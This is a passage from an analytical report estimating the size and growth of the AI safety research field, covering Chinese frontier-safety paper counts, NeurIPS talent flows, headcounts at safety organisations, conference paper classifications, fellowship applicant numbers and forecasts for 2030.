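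The other difference is probably funding. Mathematicians depended mainly on university posts, whose number barely changed. Chemists could also work for companies, and American industrial research expanded greatly between the 1930s and the 1950s. The field in the earlier example has 300 posts and 30 openings a year. If émigrés take ten of those openings, 20 remain for local graduates and the field still has 300 members. If new funding also adds 30 posts that year, 50 openings remain for local graduates and the field grows to 330.

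But the field would have grown to 330 even without the émigrés, as long as there were enough local candidates. Newcomers enlarge a field with plenty of applicants only if they also attract money for it, for example by persuading a company to open a laboratory. The same would be true of AI safety if hiring limits hold it back. The German émigrés may have attracted money, but the patent results don't include funding, so this explanation is untested.

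Bianchi and Giorcelli cite Toivanen and Väänänen's finding that engineering degrees made Finns more likely to obtain American patents. Finland had founded new technical colleges, which added teachers as well as students, whereas Italy sent its additional students to crowded universities. That may be one reason the results differed, though the two studies also measured different groups of students.

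Senior newcomers can be valuable as teachers even when posts are scarce. Borjas and Doran report that doctoral students in the United States supervised by Soviet émigrés went on to publish 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students. But the émigrés supervised only about 3 per cent of students. Students whose American supervisors had research interests similar to those of the Soviets published less than before, and Borjas and Doran estimate that this loss outweighed the gain.

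## AI safety research in China, India and South Korea

AI safety is research on how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through accidents, misuse or a loss of human control. Alignment is one part of it, and most counts cover the wider field. In China, research on the safety of frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the day, was rare before 2023, so the field can be followed there almost from its start. According to the contact model, the size of the pool hardly matters at that stage. The pool is much smaller than the educated workforce, because newcomers to technical AI safety usually need to know machine learning already.

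### Where AI researchers study and work

The Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NeurIPS) is one of the most prestigious in machine learning, and its authors are a reasonable sample of the stronger part of that pool. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang studied more than 10,000 of the 25,677 people who wrote papers for the 2025 conference for *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which the Carnegie Endowment published in September 2026. They counted each author as coming from the country where that person earned a first degree. An earlier edition did the same for 2022 with a much smaller random sample.

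| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in China | 46% | 57% |
| Work in China | 27% | 41% |
| Work in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Of those with a first degree from China, now work there | 57% | 69% |

Applied to the whole 2025 conference, China's 41 per cent comes to about 10,500 people.

China gained because more of the authors had studied there and a larger share of them stayed. If only 57 per cent had stayed, as in 2022, Chinese-educated authors working in China would have made up 32 per cent of the total in 2025 instead of 39. On a logarithmic scale, nearly half of the increase came from the higher share who stayed. The Carnegie Endowment attributes this higher share to the jobs available in China's AI industry and to tighter American visa rules, neither of which depends on how many graduates Chinese universities produce.

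The supply of new doctorates doesn't explain the whole increase either. At their earlier growth rate of 6.5 per cent a year, Chinese science and engineering doctorates would rise by 21 per cent in three years, while the share of NeurIPS authors working in China grew by 52 per cent. Even if the conference had stayed the same size, the elasticity of author numbers with respect to doctorates would be 2.2, and a growing conference would make it higher. Some of the rise may only reflect Chinese researchers submitting to NeurIPS more often or listing more co-authors.

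South Korea keeps 77 per cent of the authors it educates, second only to the United States (89 per cent). KAIST climbed twelve places to become the third-largest source of top AI researchers while fewer young people were reaching graduation age, so a growing supply of young people can't explain its rise.

India's share of top AI researchers fell by 2 percentage points, and no Indian institution made the list of leading institutions in either year. China and the United States together educated 70 per cent of the authors, and India, Europe, South Korea and all other countries educated the remaining 30 per cent. China must therefore educate at least 1.9 times as many NeurIPS authors as India, and probably many times as many, although the two countries have similar numbers of graduates. The number of Indian authors may still have grown. If the conference doubled in size, for example, a country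 that started with more than 4 per cent of authors could lose 2 percentage points and still gain authors.

### From 6 papers a month to 57

Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, keeps a database of Chinese papers on frontier safety. According to its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), the database includes papers and preprints that have a substantial contribution from Chinese authors and study large models or AI models for scientific research. Concordia leaves out safety work on smaller models, military AI, and most of AI security, which protects AI systems from theft and attack. But it includes work on watermarking, detecting faked images and tricking models into misbehaving, so the database covers much more than alignment.

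A new edition of the report came out on 14 July 2026, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. The last two figures in the table come from that edition, as reported in EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

| Period | Chinese frontier safety papers per month |
|---|---|
| April to October 2023 | 6 |
| November 2023 to April 2024 | nearly 15 |
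| June 2025 | about 36 |
| April 2026 | 57 |

*Nathan Goes to China*, an episode of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, gives a larger increase, from a couple of papers a month in 2023 to between 50 and 60 a month by mid-2026. The mid-2026 figure agrees with Concordia's, but starting from two papers a month instead of Concordia's six makes the growth look three times as large.

According to Concordia's figures, output rose 9.5-fold in about 33 months, or 2.3-fold a year. Growth was fastest at the beginning, equivalent to a more than fivefold increase per year. It slowed to about 90 per cent a year from early 2024 to June 2025, and to about 75 per cent a year over the next ten months. The last two rates depend on output in single months, which can be unusually high or low, so the slight slowdown after June 2025 may not be real.

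If Chinese science and engineering doctorates kept growing at 6.5 per cent a year, the elasticity of the number of these papers with respect to doctorates is about 13. As with the young field in the contact model, a value this high shows only that the field was growing much faster than the pool of doctorates.

Chinese AI researchers are a fairer comparison, because their number was also rising fast. If the total number of NeurIPS authors doubled between 2022 and 2025, the number working in China tripled, growing by 45 per cent a year. The elasticity of safety papers with respect to Chinese AI authors would then be 2.2 over the whole period and 1.5 since June 2025. If the total tripled instead, the elasticities would be 1.6 and 1.1. Safety research therefore seems to have grown faster than Chinese AI research as a whole, but the difference may now be small.

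Concordia's rules probably exaggerate the early growth. A professor who looked for weaknesses in small image classifiers in 2022 would not have been in the database, but would have entered it by testing a large language model in 2024. This resembles the relabelling of nanoscience, except that here the object of study changed too. Dividing the number of safety papers by the number of all Chinese papers on large models would remove this effect and show whether safety's share of that research was rising.

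Paper counts are also a poor guide to the number of researchers. NeurIPS had 4.4 unique authors per paper in 2025. At that ratio, a year of Chinese safety papers at the April 2026 rate would have about 3,000 authors. The number of people working mainly on safety is probably lower, because people in a small field tend to appear on several papers a year, and many of the authors will be students or engineers who focus on something else.

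### Professors who brought their posts with them

In 2024 Concordia identified 11 key research groups, mostly at universities in Beijing and Shanghai. To qualify, a group needed at least one researcher who had been among the last two or three authors on at least three frontier safety papers. In computer science, the last authors usually supervised the work.

In eight of the 11 groups, at least one of these senior researchers had received or been nominated for a best-paper award at a major conference, or ranked among the 2 per cent most cited in their subfield. These researchers had established careers before they appeared in a safety database. The names of their groups also reflect the fields they came from. Fudan University's group specialises in language processing, and one of Peking University's is called the Computer Vision and Digital Art Lab.

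This helps to explain how the field could grow so fast without reaching the contact model's cap on posts. A professor of language processing who takes up AI safety already has a post, a budget and students. String theory in India had no such pool of established researchers to draw on, so nearly every new member needed a new post. If safety researchers come mostly from neighbouring subjects, the cap is the number of posts in all of machine learning, and the field is still far below it.

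By July 2026 Concordia counted 28 key groups, 20 of them in universities. The number of groups rose 2.5-fold from 2024 and the number of papers 3.8-fold, which suggests that existing groups also expanded. But the two measures aren't independent, because when everyone publishes more, more groups pass the three-paper threshold even if nobody new has entered the field. Changes in Concordia's requirements also affect the count, which fell from 13 groups in October 2023 to 11 the next spring only because the requirements became stricter.

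A field that grows this way can also shrink quickly. Professors who moved into safety without changing jobs can move out just as easily, for example if grants or students' interests shift to another part of AI. A country with permanent posts for safety research is better protected against this.

### Hardly any independent organisations

The host of The Cognitive Revolution, who spent two weeks in China in July 2026, describes the lack of independent nonprofits as the deepest structural difference from the United States. He says most of the Western field came from small groups that persuaded a wealthy patron to back an unpopular idea. In China, people with conventional academic careers do the same kind of research in universities. He spoke to only some of those involved, but Concordia's list of groups is consistent with his account.

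Lack of money is one reason. Nick Corvino argues in an October 2026 essay in the newsletter ChinaTalk, cited by EconoTimes, that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money" and few full-time jobs to apply for. No published figures show how much they receive. Charitable money is available in China more generally, since donors gave 14.6 billion yuan to scientific research in 2023. A thousandth of that would be about US$2 million a year, enough to pay perhaps a few dozen researchers.

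Foreign donors can't easily fill the gap. A foreign nonprofit has to register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, and money for temporary projects has to pass through the partner's bank account. Corvino argues that these rules favour established institutions. The rules probably also limit who can start a group, because a young researcher with an unusual idea first has to convince a university or a state laboratory.

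Companies could also provide safety research posts, but there is little public evidence of how many they offer. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released since 2021. It could match published safety results to only 31 of them, and nine of those results were available by launch. The companies may have run tests without publishing the results, so this is weak evidence about staffing. The low share is compatible with the podcast's figure of five in ten Chinese companies publishing safety evaluations, because a company needs to publish only once to count.

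Chinese companies appear to be hiring more AI safety researchers. A ByteDance team was already among Concordia's 11 groups in 2024, and Concordia AI noted in October 2026 that the company had a new safety department. In November, Huazhong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba agreed to set up a joint research centre with nine initial projects, according to TMTPost's *华中科技大学与阿里巴巴联合成立AI前沿安全研究中心*.

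Some people in the field expected the lack of independent organisations to prevent growth altogether. The 2023 forum post *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* reviewed more than five years of attempts to build a field in China by Chinese effective altruists, whose movement had funded much early safety work in the West. Its author concluded "I see no field" and expected the same after five more years if nothing changed. The post blamed a lack of people who could work in both the Western movement and Chinese technical circles. The general supply of people wasn't the obstacle, since the post also mentioned many bright students and recently laid-off researchers looking for the next big thing.

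The prediction was wrong about the field, since output rose more than ninefold in the following three years, though it may have been right about that route into it. Most of the growth came through universities rather than organisations like those in California.

### Did the official bodies come first?

China now has several official or semi-official bodies for AI safety. If they caused the rise in papers, they should have existed before it.

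| Date | Step | Papers per month around that time |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2018 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence founded | – |
| November 2023 | China signs the Bletchley Declaration at the first global AI safety summit, in Britain | 6, rising to nearly 15 |
| December 2024 | 17 Chinese AI companies sign voluntary safety commitments | between 15 and 36 |
| February 2025 | China AI Safety and Development Association launched | between 15 and 36 |
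| 31 March 2026 | AI safety group of the national standards committee first meets | 57 |
| July 2026 | AI safety hub opens at Tsinghua University | 50 to 60 |

The China AI Safety and Development Association is China's counterpart to the government AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States founded in 2023. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, describe it as a coalition of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy and research bodies under the industry ministry. Its main job is to represent China abroad, and it doesn't test models itself. In a later AI Frontiers article, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, they add that the association had no dedicated staff or budget of its own.

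With no staff or money, the association can't have hired anyone, and it came too late to start the growth. 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance* dates it to 2024 instead of February 2025, but output had already more than doubled by that earlier date. The growth in research may instead have led to the association, which Singer and colleagues trace to a small group of Chinese scientists who began to worry about AI risks in the late 2010s, and to well-connected experts who later won official support for a national body.

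The Tsinghua hub opened later still, a few days before Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2026. The podcast's host attended the launch and reports that the founding board has five members, including a European professor who is taking a position at Tsinghua. The hub plans to host visiting researchers from abroad and to pay for its students to visit similar centres elsewhere. Speakers at the launch named Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI as models. They said the money came from neither the government nor the university, and the host guessed that it was philanthropic. If he is right, the hub is an exception to the usual funding pattern. The hub may raise the recruitment rate, but any effect on the number of papers would hardly be visible before 2027.

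The general-purpose laboratories that do the research are older than these specialised bodies, and they published safety papers before the bodies were set up. Shanghai AI Lab, a government-backed institute, co-authored about one in ten of the papers in Concordia's latest count. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* notes that the laboratory's main purpose is to support the Chinese AI industry and that safety isn't its stated focus. Yet by the spring of 2024 it had published SALAD-Bench, a set of standard safety test questions, and resources of this type are widely cited. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, also chairs the new standards group, according to *AI Safety in China #26*.

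That order contradicts the idea that a field needs its own programme before it can grow. It is consistent with the broader institutional account, because the research depended on posts, computers and students at universities and state laboratories, which China had built up for AI in general.

Political signals could also have encouraged researchers, even without new organisations or grants. China sent a delegation of academics led by a vice minister to the Bletchley summit, as DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* describes. Output more than doubled over the following winter, but some of those papers must have been under way before the summit. Companies were also releasing many more large models at the time, which gave researchers more to study. The monthly averages are too coarse to separate these causes.

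### What proportional growth would predict for India and South Korea

Concordia tracks only Chinese research, so it has no equivalent series for India or South Korea. A forecaster can still scale the Chinese figures in proportion to population to estimate research in those countries, but the result depends heavily on which population the forecaster chooses.

| If frontier safety papers were proportional to | India, papers per month | South Korea, papers per month |
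|---|---|---|
| The educated workforce | about 57 | – |
| Computer science papers | about 27 | – |
| Researchers in all fields | about 8 | about 11 |

The first Indian figure equals China's because each country has about 100 million graduates. The second uses each country's share of the world's computer science papers, about 30 per cent for China and 14 per cent for India. The third uses the researcher totals given earlier, although India's is from 2020 and the other two are from 2022.

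The lowest Indian figure is probably the most realistic. Nanoscience output also seemed to follow the number of researchers rather than graduates, and India's weak position at NeurIPS suggests a low figure too. India publishes many computer science papers, but few of its institutions seem to do the kind of machine-learning research from which frontier safety researchers are recruited. South Korea might exceed its figure of 11 papers a month, since KAIST ranks highly and most Korean-educated authors stay there.

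Counting Indian papers under Concordia's rules would help test whether the field grows in proportion to a country's educated workforce. If India published 50 a month, the evidence for proportional growth would be much stronger than in any of the earlier cases, while five a month would mean that the number of graduates was again a poor guide to the field's size.

Both countries have government-backed AI safety institutes, but these are a poor measure of the field's size. Singer and colleagues group India's institute with those of Canada, France and China, which all combine existing organisations instead of creating a new agency. Such a coalition can give existing researchers a reason to work on safety and an official partner abroad, but it doesn't add posts unless it comes with a budget for hiring. Counting each institute as a new research group would therefore count some people twice.

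### How the definition changes the ranking

A country's safety share is the fraction of its AI research that concerns safety. The following rough estimate for China uses computer science as the base instead. If the world publishes about 3 million papers a year in all fields, China publishes about 840,000, of which some 115,000 are in computer science. At the April 2026 rate, China would publish 684 frontier safety papers a year, or 0.6 per cent of its computer science papers. The true share could easily be half as large, because the base is a few years older than the safety count and Concordia includes preprints. As a fraction of AI papers alone, the share would be higher.

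A wider definition would raise the share, possibly by a lot. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and Chinese organisations often treat the two as one subject. The nine projects at the Huazhong centre, for example, cover attacks on large models, the security of AI agents and software, and data privacy. Most would probably fall outside Concordia's database, but a search for papers on AI *anquan* would find them. The podcast's host also found that Chinese safety researchers put more weight on reliability and the protection of minors than American researchers do.

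Comparisons between countries are just as sensitive to what counts as safety research. The host asked AI models how many safety papers researchers in the United States and other English-speaking countries publish each month, and the answers ranged from 50 to a few hundred, depending on the definition. These are guesses, but the range is plausible. China would already have caught up with the lowest estimate but would publish only a fraction of the highest.

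A wider definition of AI safety can reverse a ranking of countries. Suppose one country publishes 60 papers a year on loss of control and catastrophic misuse, and 100 on bias, privacy and harmful content. Its neighbour publishes 20 on the first group of topics and 200 on the second. The first country leads by 60 to 20 under a narrow definition that covers only the first group, but trails by 160 to 220 under a broad one that covers both. Some government institutes also concentrate on privacy and bias, while others concentrate on catastrophic risks. Forecasts for the alignment field therefore need a count that uses the same narrow definition in every country, even if a broader count is easier to find.

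## Forecasting the size of the alignment field

The available counts cover AI safety as a whole. Between 2022 and 2025, the staff of organisations that specialise in safety roughly doubled, while the number of safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences rose more than fifteenfold. A forecaster therefore has to decide what to count before choosing a growth rate.

### Staff at safety organisations

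Stephen McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) gives totals of about 300 full-time equivalents in technical research and 100 in policy, governance and other non-technical work. By September 2025 his totals were about 600 and 500. The technical total is closer to the size of the alignment field, although it includes people who work on AI security or test models for dangerous abilities.

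The 2025 list has 70 technical organisations and university groups, 67 of them still active, with 604 FTEs. McAleese made an intuitive guess at each one's FTE count after looking at its team page, its staff on LinkedIn and its published work. The 2025 total implies quite different growth rates depending on the starting figure.

| Starting point | Growth per year to 2025 |
|---|---|
| About 300 in 2022, as counted at the time | 26% |
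| About 400 in 2022, reconstructed from founding dates and 2025 staff numbers | 16% |
| At most 30 in 2015, as one researcher remembers it | at least 35% |
| Curve fitted to reconstructed totals for 2010–2025 | 21% |

McAleese had no record of how many people each organisation employed in earlier years, so he reconstructed the totals by giving every organisation its 2025 size from the year it began. Google DeepMind, for example, has 30 safety researchers in the data from 2010 onwards. This makes the early totals too high and the growth rate too low. When a researcher who remembered the period questioned the figure of about 50 for 2015, McAleese accepted that it was too high.

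The method also hides hiring by existing organisations. The curve rises only when someone founds a new one, so the 21 per cent is closer to a growth rate for foundings than for jobs.

New organisations seem to have been important. Those founded in 2023 or later employed about 240 technical staff in 2025, or two-fifths of the total. The largest was the British government's AI Security Institute, with 50. Some of the 240 presumably came from older safety organisations, so the new ones added fewer people than that to the field. Still, the institutional account predicts this pattern of growth through new institutes and state programmes.

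McAleese's 2022 model forecast 484 technical FTEs for 2025, which was 20 per cent too low. The model assumed growth of 28 per cent a year, so its figure for 2022 must have been about 230, well below the 300 he had counted. Growth at the same rate from 300 gives 629 for 2025, only 4 per cent too high. If the field had instead grown in proportion to the number of graduates, at an assumed 3 per cent a year, it would have reached only 328.

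This comparison makes the trend look better than it should, because McAleese searched more widely in 2025 and found organisations he had missed before. But even starting from the reconstructed figure of 400, growth of 3 per cent a year gives 437, which is more than a quarter too low.

The curve flattened slightly in 2025, and one reader asked whether the field was levelling off. McAleese replied that he had made the count in September, before some of that year's new organisations had been founded. New organisations also tend to be small and hard to find at first, so a list like this will usually undercount the latest year, and the flattening isn't good evidence that the field is levelling off.

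### People missing from the count

A headcount of safety organisations leaves out people who do the same work elsewhere. McAleese's total wouldn't include a university researcher who splits the week between new alignment methods and ordinary language-model research, or someone who works on safety full-time in a department that doesn't use the word. Even the listed groups may be larger than the count suggests. McAleese counted 10 FTEs at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group, but one of its members put the number at about 18.

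The technical list includes only one Chinese group, at Peking University, with 10 people, whereas Concordia AI had identified 28 key groups in China by July 2026. If each of the other 27 had the equivalent of five full-time safety researchers, they would add 135 people, or 22 per cent.

The largest gap is probably in the AI companies. McAleese counted 85 technical safety researchers across OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, whose figures appear in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at those three companies and xAI, apparently in early 2026. They made up 3.4 per cent of the four companies' combined workforce of more than 11,000. OpenAI had about 200 of them and xAI two or three. Replacing McAleese's 85 with Olson's 373 would raise the technical total from 604 to about 890.

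That probably goes too far because, as Mentat points out, the figure has no clear definition of safety work. It may include people who write usage policies or filter harmful content, and McAleese would not have counted them as technical researchers. The companies also had several more months to hire.

Another reader noticed that McAleese had revised his figures for past years upwards. The reader calculated that if the 2025 figure is too low by as much as the earlier ones seemed to be, the true number is 50 to 100 per cent higher, or roughly 900 to 1,200. Part of the upward revision came from the new way of reconstructing early years, so this correction is probably too large as well.

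The non-technical count has the opposite problem. In 2022 McAleese counted 5 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a British research centre with 21 research fellows, because many of them also worked elsewhere. In 2025 he counted 25. A member of the centre then commented that perhaps a quarter of those 25 worked on the governance of very advanced AI, which would be about 6 people. The fivefold increase came almost entirely from a change in what McAleese counted, and some of the rise from 100 to 500 in all non-technical staff must have the same cause.

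### Safety papers at three conferences

Paper counts include work by people outside the specialised organisations. In July 2026 researchers published a classification of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML. A language model read each title and abstract and sorted the paper into one of four classes: AI safety, truthfulness and explainability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities.

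As a test of proportional growth, the third column of the table shows how many safety papers there would have been if safety had kept its 2022 share.

| Year | Safety papers | Expected at the 2022 share | Accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | – | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | – | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | – | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 64 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
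| 2024 | 370 | 86 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 118 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 115 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

By 2025 the proportional forecast was too low by a factor of 6.3. Chance can't explain an error that large. A count of 48 papers might easily have been 41 or 55 by chance, but that would move the forecast only to about 100 or 135.

Between 2022 and 2025, the number of safety papers grew 15.5-fold and the number of all accepted papers grew 2.45-fold, so the elasticity of safety papers with respect to all accepted papers was ln(15.5) / ln(2.45), or about 3.1. If the number of graduates grew by 3 per cent a year, the elasticity with respect to graduates would be about 31, but we can learn very little about graduates from a value that high.

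Extrapolating the trend would have failed too. The number of safety papers rose 5.3-fold from 2019 to 2022, and another 5.3-fold rise would have brought it to 256 in 2025, about a third of the actual number. Most of the error comes from 2024, when safety's share of all papers nearly tripled. The share then grew by 46 per cent in 2025 and 37 per cent in 2026. Even at 37 per cent a year, it would reach about 30 per cent by 2030, which seems implausible, so growth will probably slow further.

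Over the same three years, safety papers grew much faster than machine-learning research as a whole, but headcount at dedicated safety organisations grew more slowly. The elasticity of McAleese's technical FTEs with respect to all accepted papers was about 0.8 if the field started from 300 people in 2022, and about 0.5 if it started from 400.

Some of this difference may have arisen because authors relabelled existing work, as in nanoscience. A change in the classifier's standards can't have caused the growth, because it used the same rules for every year. For relabelling alone to explain the excess over the proportional forecast, 626 of the 744 safety papers in 2025 (84 per cent) would have to be relabelled work. That is hard to believe, especially since large language models also gave researchers new problems to study.

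The boundary of the safety class is uncertain as well. The people who built the classification describe the line between safety and neighbouring subjects such as hallucination and explainability as fuzzy. Nearly three-quarters of the safety papers fall into four areas:

- Interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model: 657 papers.
- Alignment training, which shapes how a model behaves: 457.
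- Adversarial robustness, which protects models against inputs designed to fool them: 298.
- Red-teaming, which looks for ways to make a model misbehave: 286.

Companies would want much of this work even if they were not concerned about losing control of AI. Papers closer to that concern are rare. In eight years, 34 dealt mainly with scheming and deception by AI systems, and nine with control, the study of how to use a model safely when it may be working against its developers. A narrow count would be far smaller but would also miss a lot, because safety researchers publish much of their work as preprints, reports and blog posts.

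### Applicants, mentors and money

The pool of potential recruits is far from exhausted. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that about 519,000 people in the United States were designing, training or deploying AI systems in March 2026. McAleese's worldwide total for the alignment field is about 0.1 per cent of that. In the contact model, the size of the pool hardly affects growth when so few of its members have been recruited.

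Many people also want to join the field. MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers, accepted 33 per cent of its applicants in summer 2022. In summer 2026 it made offers to 126 of 2,203 applicants, or 5.7 per cent, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. Many other research fellowships in the field accept fewer than 3 per cent.

Low acceptance rates don't show how many rejected applicants could have done the work. In the MATS selection, 804 people got as far as applying to particular mentors, and mentors ranked 189 of them. Sixty-three of those 189 ended up on the waiting list. Accepting everyone a mentor ranked would have made the programme 1.5 times as large, whereas accepting all applicants would have made it more than 17 times as large. The real surplus of capable applicants is probably somewhere between, because an earlier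 scoring round eliminated 1,187 people whom the mentors never considered. MATS designed that round to leave mentors with a manageable number of applications.

Fellowships are temporary too. By one estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, three to four times McAleese's total for the whole technical field. If even a third of them found full-time research jobs, the field would more than double within a year. Most probably won't find such jobs, though some people complete several fellowships and others take jobs that the headcount misses.

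AI companies also run temporary fellowships. Anthropic has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025, and OpenAI began a safety fellowship in September 2026 that runs until February 2027. A fellow who stays for five months adds about 0.4 FTE to the year's total, so a headcount would overstate how much these programmes contribute.

Employers nevertheless complain of a shortage. METR, which tests what new AI models can do, has 35 staff and offers salaries of up to US$503,000. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR can raise the money it needs and would ideally be many times larger, but can't find enough people. The Chinese financial site 金融界 gives a detailed account of the interview in *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026).

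Interviews by MATS help explain why there are too many applicants and too few recruits. In late 2025, 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders told MATS that the field lacks senior researchers to supervise newcomers. Each senior researcher can guide only a few people before the quality of supervision suffers, even when there is money for more. Organisations therefore look for recruits who need little supervision, mostly people with years of experience. Some of the larger organisations could have supervised more people but couldn't get approval for more posts.

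These are employers' impressions, and MATS, which trains junior researchers, has an interest in how people see the problem. But the explanation fits METR's experience and the large number of applicants. It also means that more graduates would do little for the field in the short run, since they would add to the demand for supervision.

Organizations can't solve the shortage of alignment researchers by poaching from each other. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) announced that he would be joining METR. His move gives METR a senior researcher but doesn't increase the total number of researchers unless Anthropic replaces him with someone from outside the field.

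Employers' caution may be one reason posts in AI safety often stay empty for months, despite strong interest from applicants. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews, 18 of them with experienced professionals trying to enter the field. One organisation received 670 applications for one special projects post. Some employers say they would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad appointment. One candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team.

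However, one organisation found that applicants with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, so the caution has some basis. Most of the people interviewed came from fields such as law, policy and operations, and their experience may not apply to technical research.

Money seems to be less of an obstacle than people, but it is limited. Only 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on grants for AI safety, which total hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Some of these grantmakers report passing over promising projects because they lack the time to assess them. Well over half of the philanthropic money probably comes from one foundation, Coefficient Giving. Assuming each researcher costs US$300,000 a year, 604 researchers cost about US$180 million and 1,570 would cost about US$470 million. Companies and governments pay for many researchers, so philanthropists wouldn't have to cover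 the whole increase.

Researchers who already have jobs elsewhere avoid most of these limits. Of the nine safety papers at the conferences in 2019, five had backing from a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text was available had such backing, or 16 per cent. Papers with known backing increased 30-fold, while those without it increased 200-fold, from 4 to 804.

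The search could miss links that authors mention only in an appendix, so the figure for 2026 is probably somewhat higher than 16 per cent. Even so, most of the growth seems to come from people in ordinary university departments and companies. Like the professors behind much of China's safety research, they already had jobs when they took up the subject. This explains much of why the number of papers grew so much faster than the staff of safety organisations.

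### Three forecasts for 2030

All three forecasts start from McAleese's 604 technical FTEs in 2025 and use his definition of the field.

The proportional forecast assumes that the number of graduates grows by 3 per cent a year, roughly the rate at which Indian student numbers grew in the nine years to 2023–24. The trend forecast continues McAleese's 21 per cent a year. The forecast limited by posts assumes that:

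- safety organisations add 100 posts a year, about the average increase between his two counts;
- they fill every post and replace everyone who leaves;
- additional graduates and applicants don't lead anyone to create more posts.

| Forecast | Calculation | FTEs in 2030 | Range under other assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to graduates | 604 × 1.03⁵ | about 700 | 670–730 (2 to 4% a year) |
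| Limited by posts | 604 + 5 × 100 | about 1,100 | 850–1,600 (50 to 200 posts a year) |
| Trend | 604 × 1.21⁵ | about 1,570 | 1,270–1,920 (16 to 26% a year) |

The proportional forecast is almost certainly too low. It implies fewer than 100 additional people in five years, about as many as the field added each year between 2022 and 2025. Two new government institutes the size of Britain's would add more than that. The forecast would come true only if the field's growth stopped almost at once, for example because the field lost its main philanthropic funder or several AI companies closed their safety teams. Even then, the match with the number of graduates would be a coincidence.

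Under the trend forecast, the field must add about 130 people in 2026 and about 270 in 2030, besides replacing those who leave. The number of people able to supervise must also grow by 21 per cent a year, unless each of them takes on more newcomers. Many people who joined as juniors around 2025 would therefore have to be leading teams well before 2030. MATS has moved to three fellowship rounds a year to try to speed this up (MATS, 2026). If new researchers take eight or ten years to become good supervisors, growth will fall below the trend before 2030.

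A forecast based on the trend could also be too low. Chris Painter, METR's president, thinks the field could expand very quickly if industry standards or government rules became clear, and that more AI company employees might then join organisations like his. 金融界 reports that Congress is discussing a bill to require outside safety audits of large AI developers. Such a law would give companies a reason to pay for auditors regardless of what philanthropists chose to fund, and could add hundreds of jobs within a year or two.

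For the same reason, the forecast limited by posts is the most sensitive to political decisions. Its 100 new posts a year is an average, since a new institute may open with 50 people and then hardly grow. Five more institutes of that size, on top of the usual increase, would raise the 2030 total from 1,100 to 1,350. If AI companies stopped hiring for safety, the total could instead be 850 or less. The forecast also fails if the definition of the field widens to include professors who already have posts, because their number can grow without anyone creating new posts.

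A reasonable range for the field's size in 2030 is 850 to 1,900, with about 1,300 as a fair central estimate. This estimate is somewhat above the forecast limited by posts because new organisations have found funding every year so far. It is below the trend because supervisors are scarce. The true uncertainty is wider than this range, since small fields fluctuate more than large ones.

These figures hold only for a count made the same way. If the true total in 2025 was 900 to 1,200 and the percentage growth is the same, the central estimate for 2030 rises to about 1,900 to 2,600.

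### When AI does part of the research

Until recently, it was fairly safe to assume that twice as many researchers would do about twice as much research. AI systems now write code, run experiments and review papers, so the amount of research can change even if the number of researchers doesn't. For example, doing the conference classification by hand would have meant reading 55,794 titles and abstracts. At five minutes a paper, that would have taken one person about 4,650 hours, or well over two years of full-time work.

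A simple formula shows how large the effect could be. If AI does a fraction *f* of the work that researchers used to do, and people spend all of the time they save on the rest, then

research effort = *N* / (1 − *f*)

where *N* is the number of people and effort is in units of one researcher working without AI.

| Share of the work done by AI | Effort with 700 people | Effort with 1,100 people | Effort with 1,570 people |
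|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 1,100 | 1,570 |
| 50% | 1,400 | 2,200 | 3,140 |
| 80% | 3,500 | 5,500 | 7,850 |

Raising automation from 50 to 80 per cent multiplies effort by 2.5, which is more than the ratio of the highest headcount forecast to the lowest. A field of 700 people with 80 per cent automation would do more research than one of 1,570 with 50 per cent.

The formula overstates the gain because it leaves out the time people need to check what AI produces. If checking a task takes a quarter as long as doing it, then at 80 per cent automation people still do 20 per cent of the original work and spend as much time again on checking. Effort then rises 2.5-fold instead of fivefold. Checking also takes skill. The people MATS interviewed said that experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, but junior engineers often accept it and somebody has to rewrite it later.

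Automation also makes paper counts a less reliable measure of the number of researchers. If AI helps each researcher finish twice as many papers, the number of papers doubles while the field stays the same size. This may explain some of the growth in safety papers since 2024. But AI would also increase output in machine learning generally, so it doesn't easily explain why safety's share of accepted papers rose.

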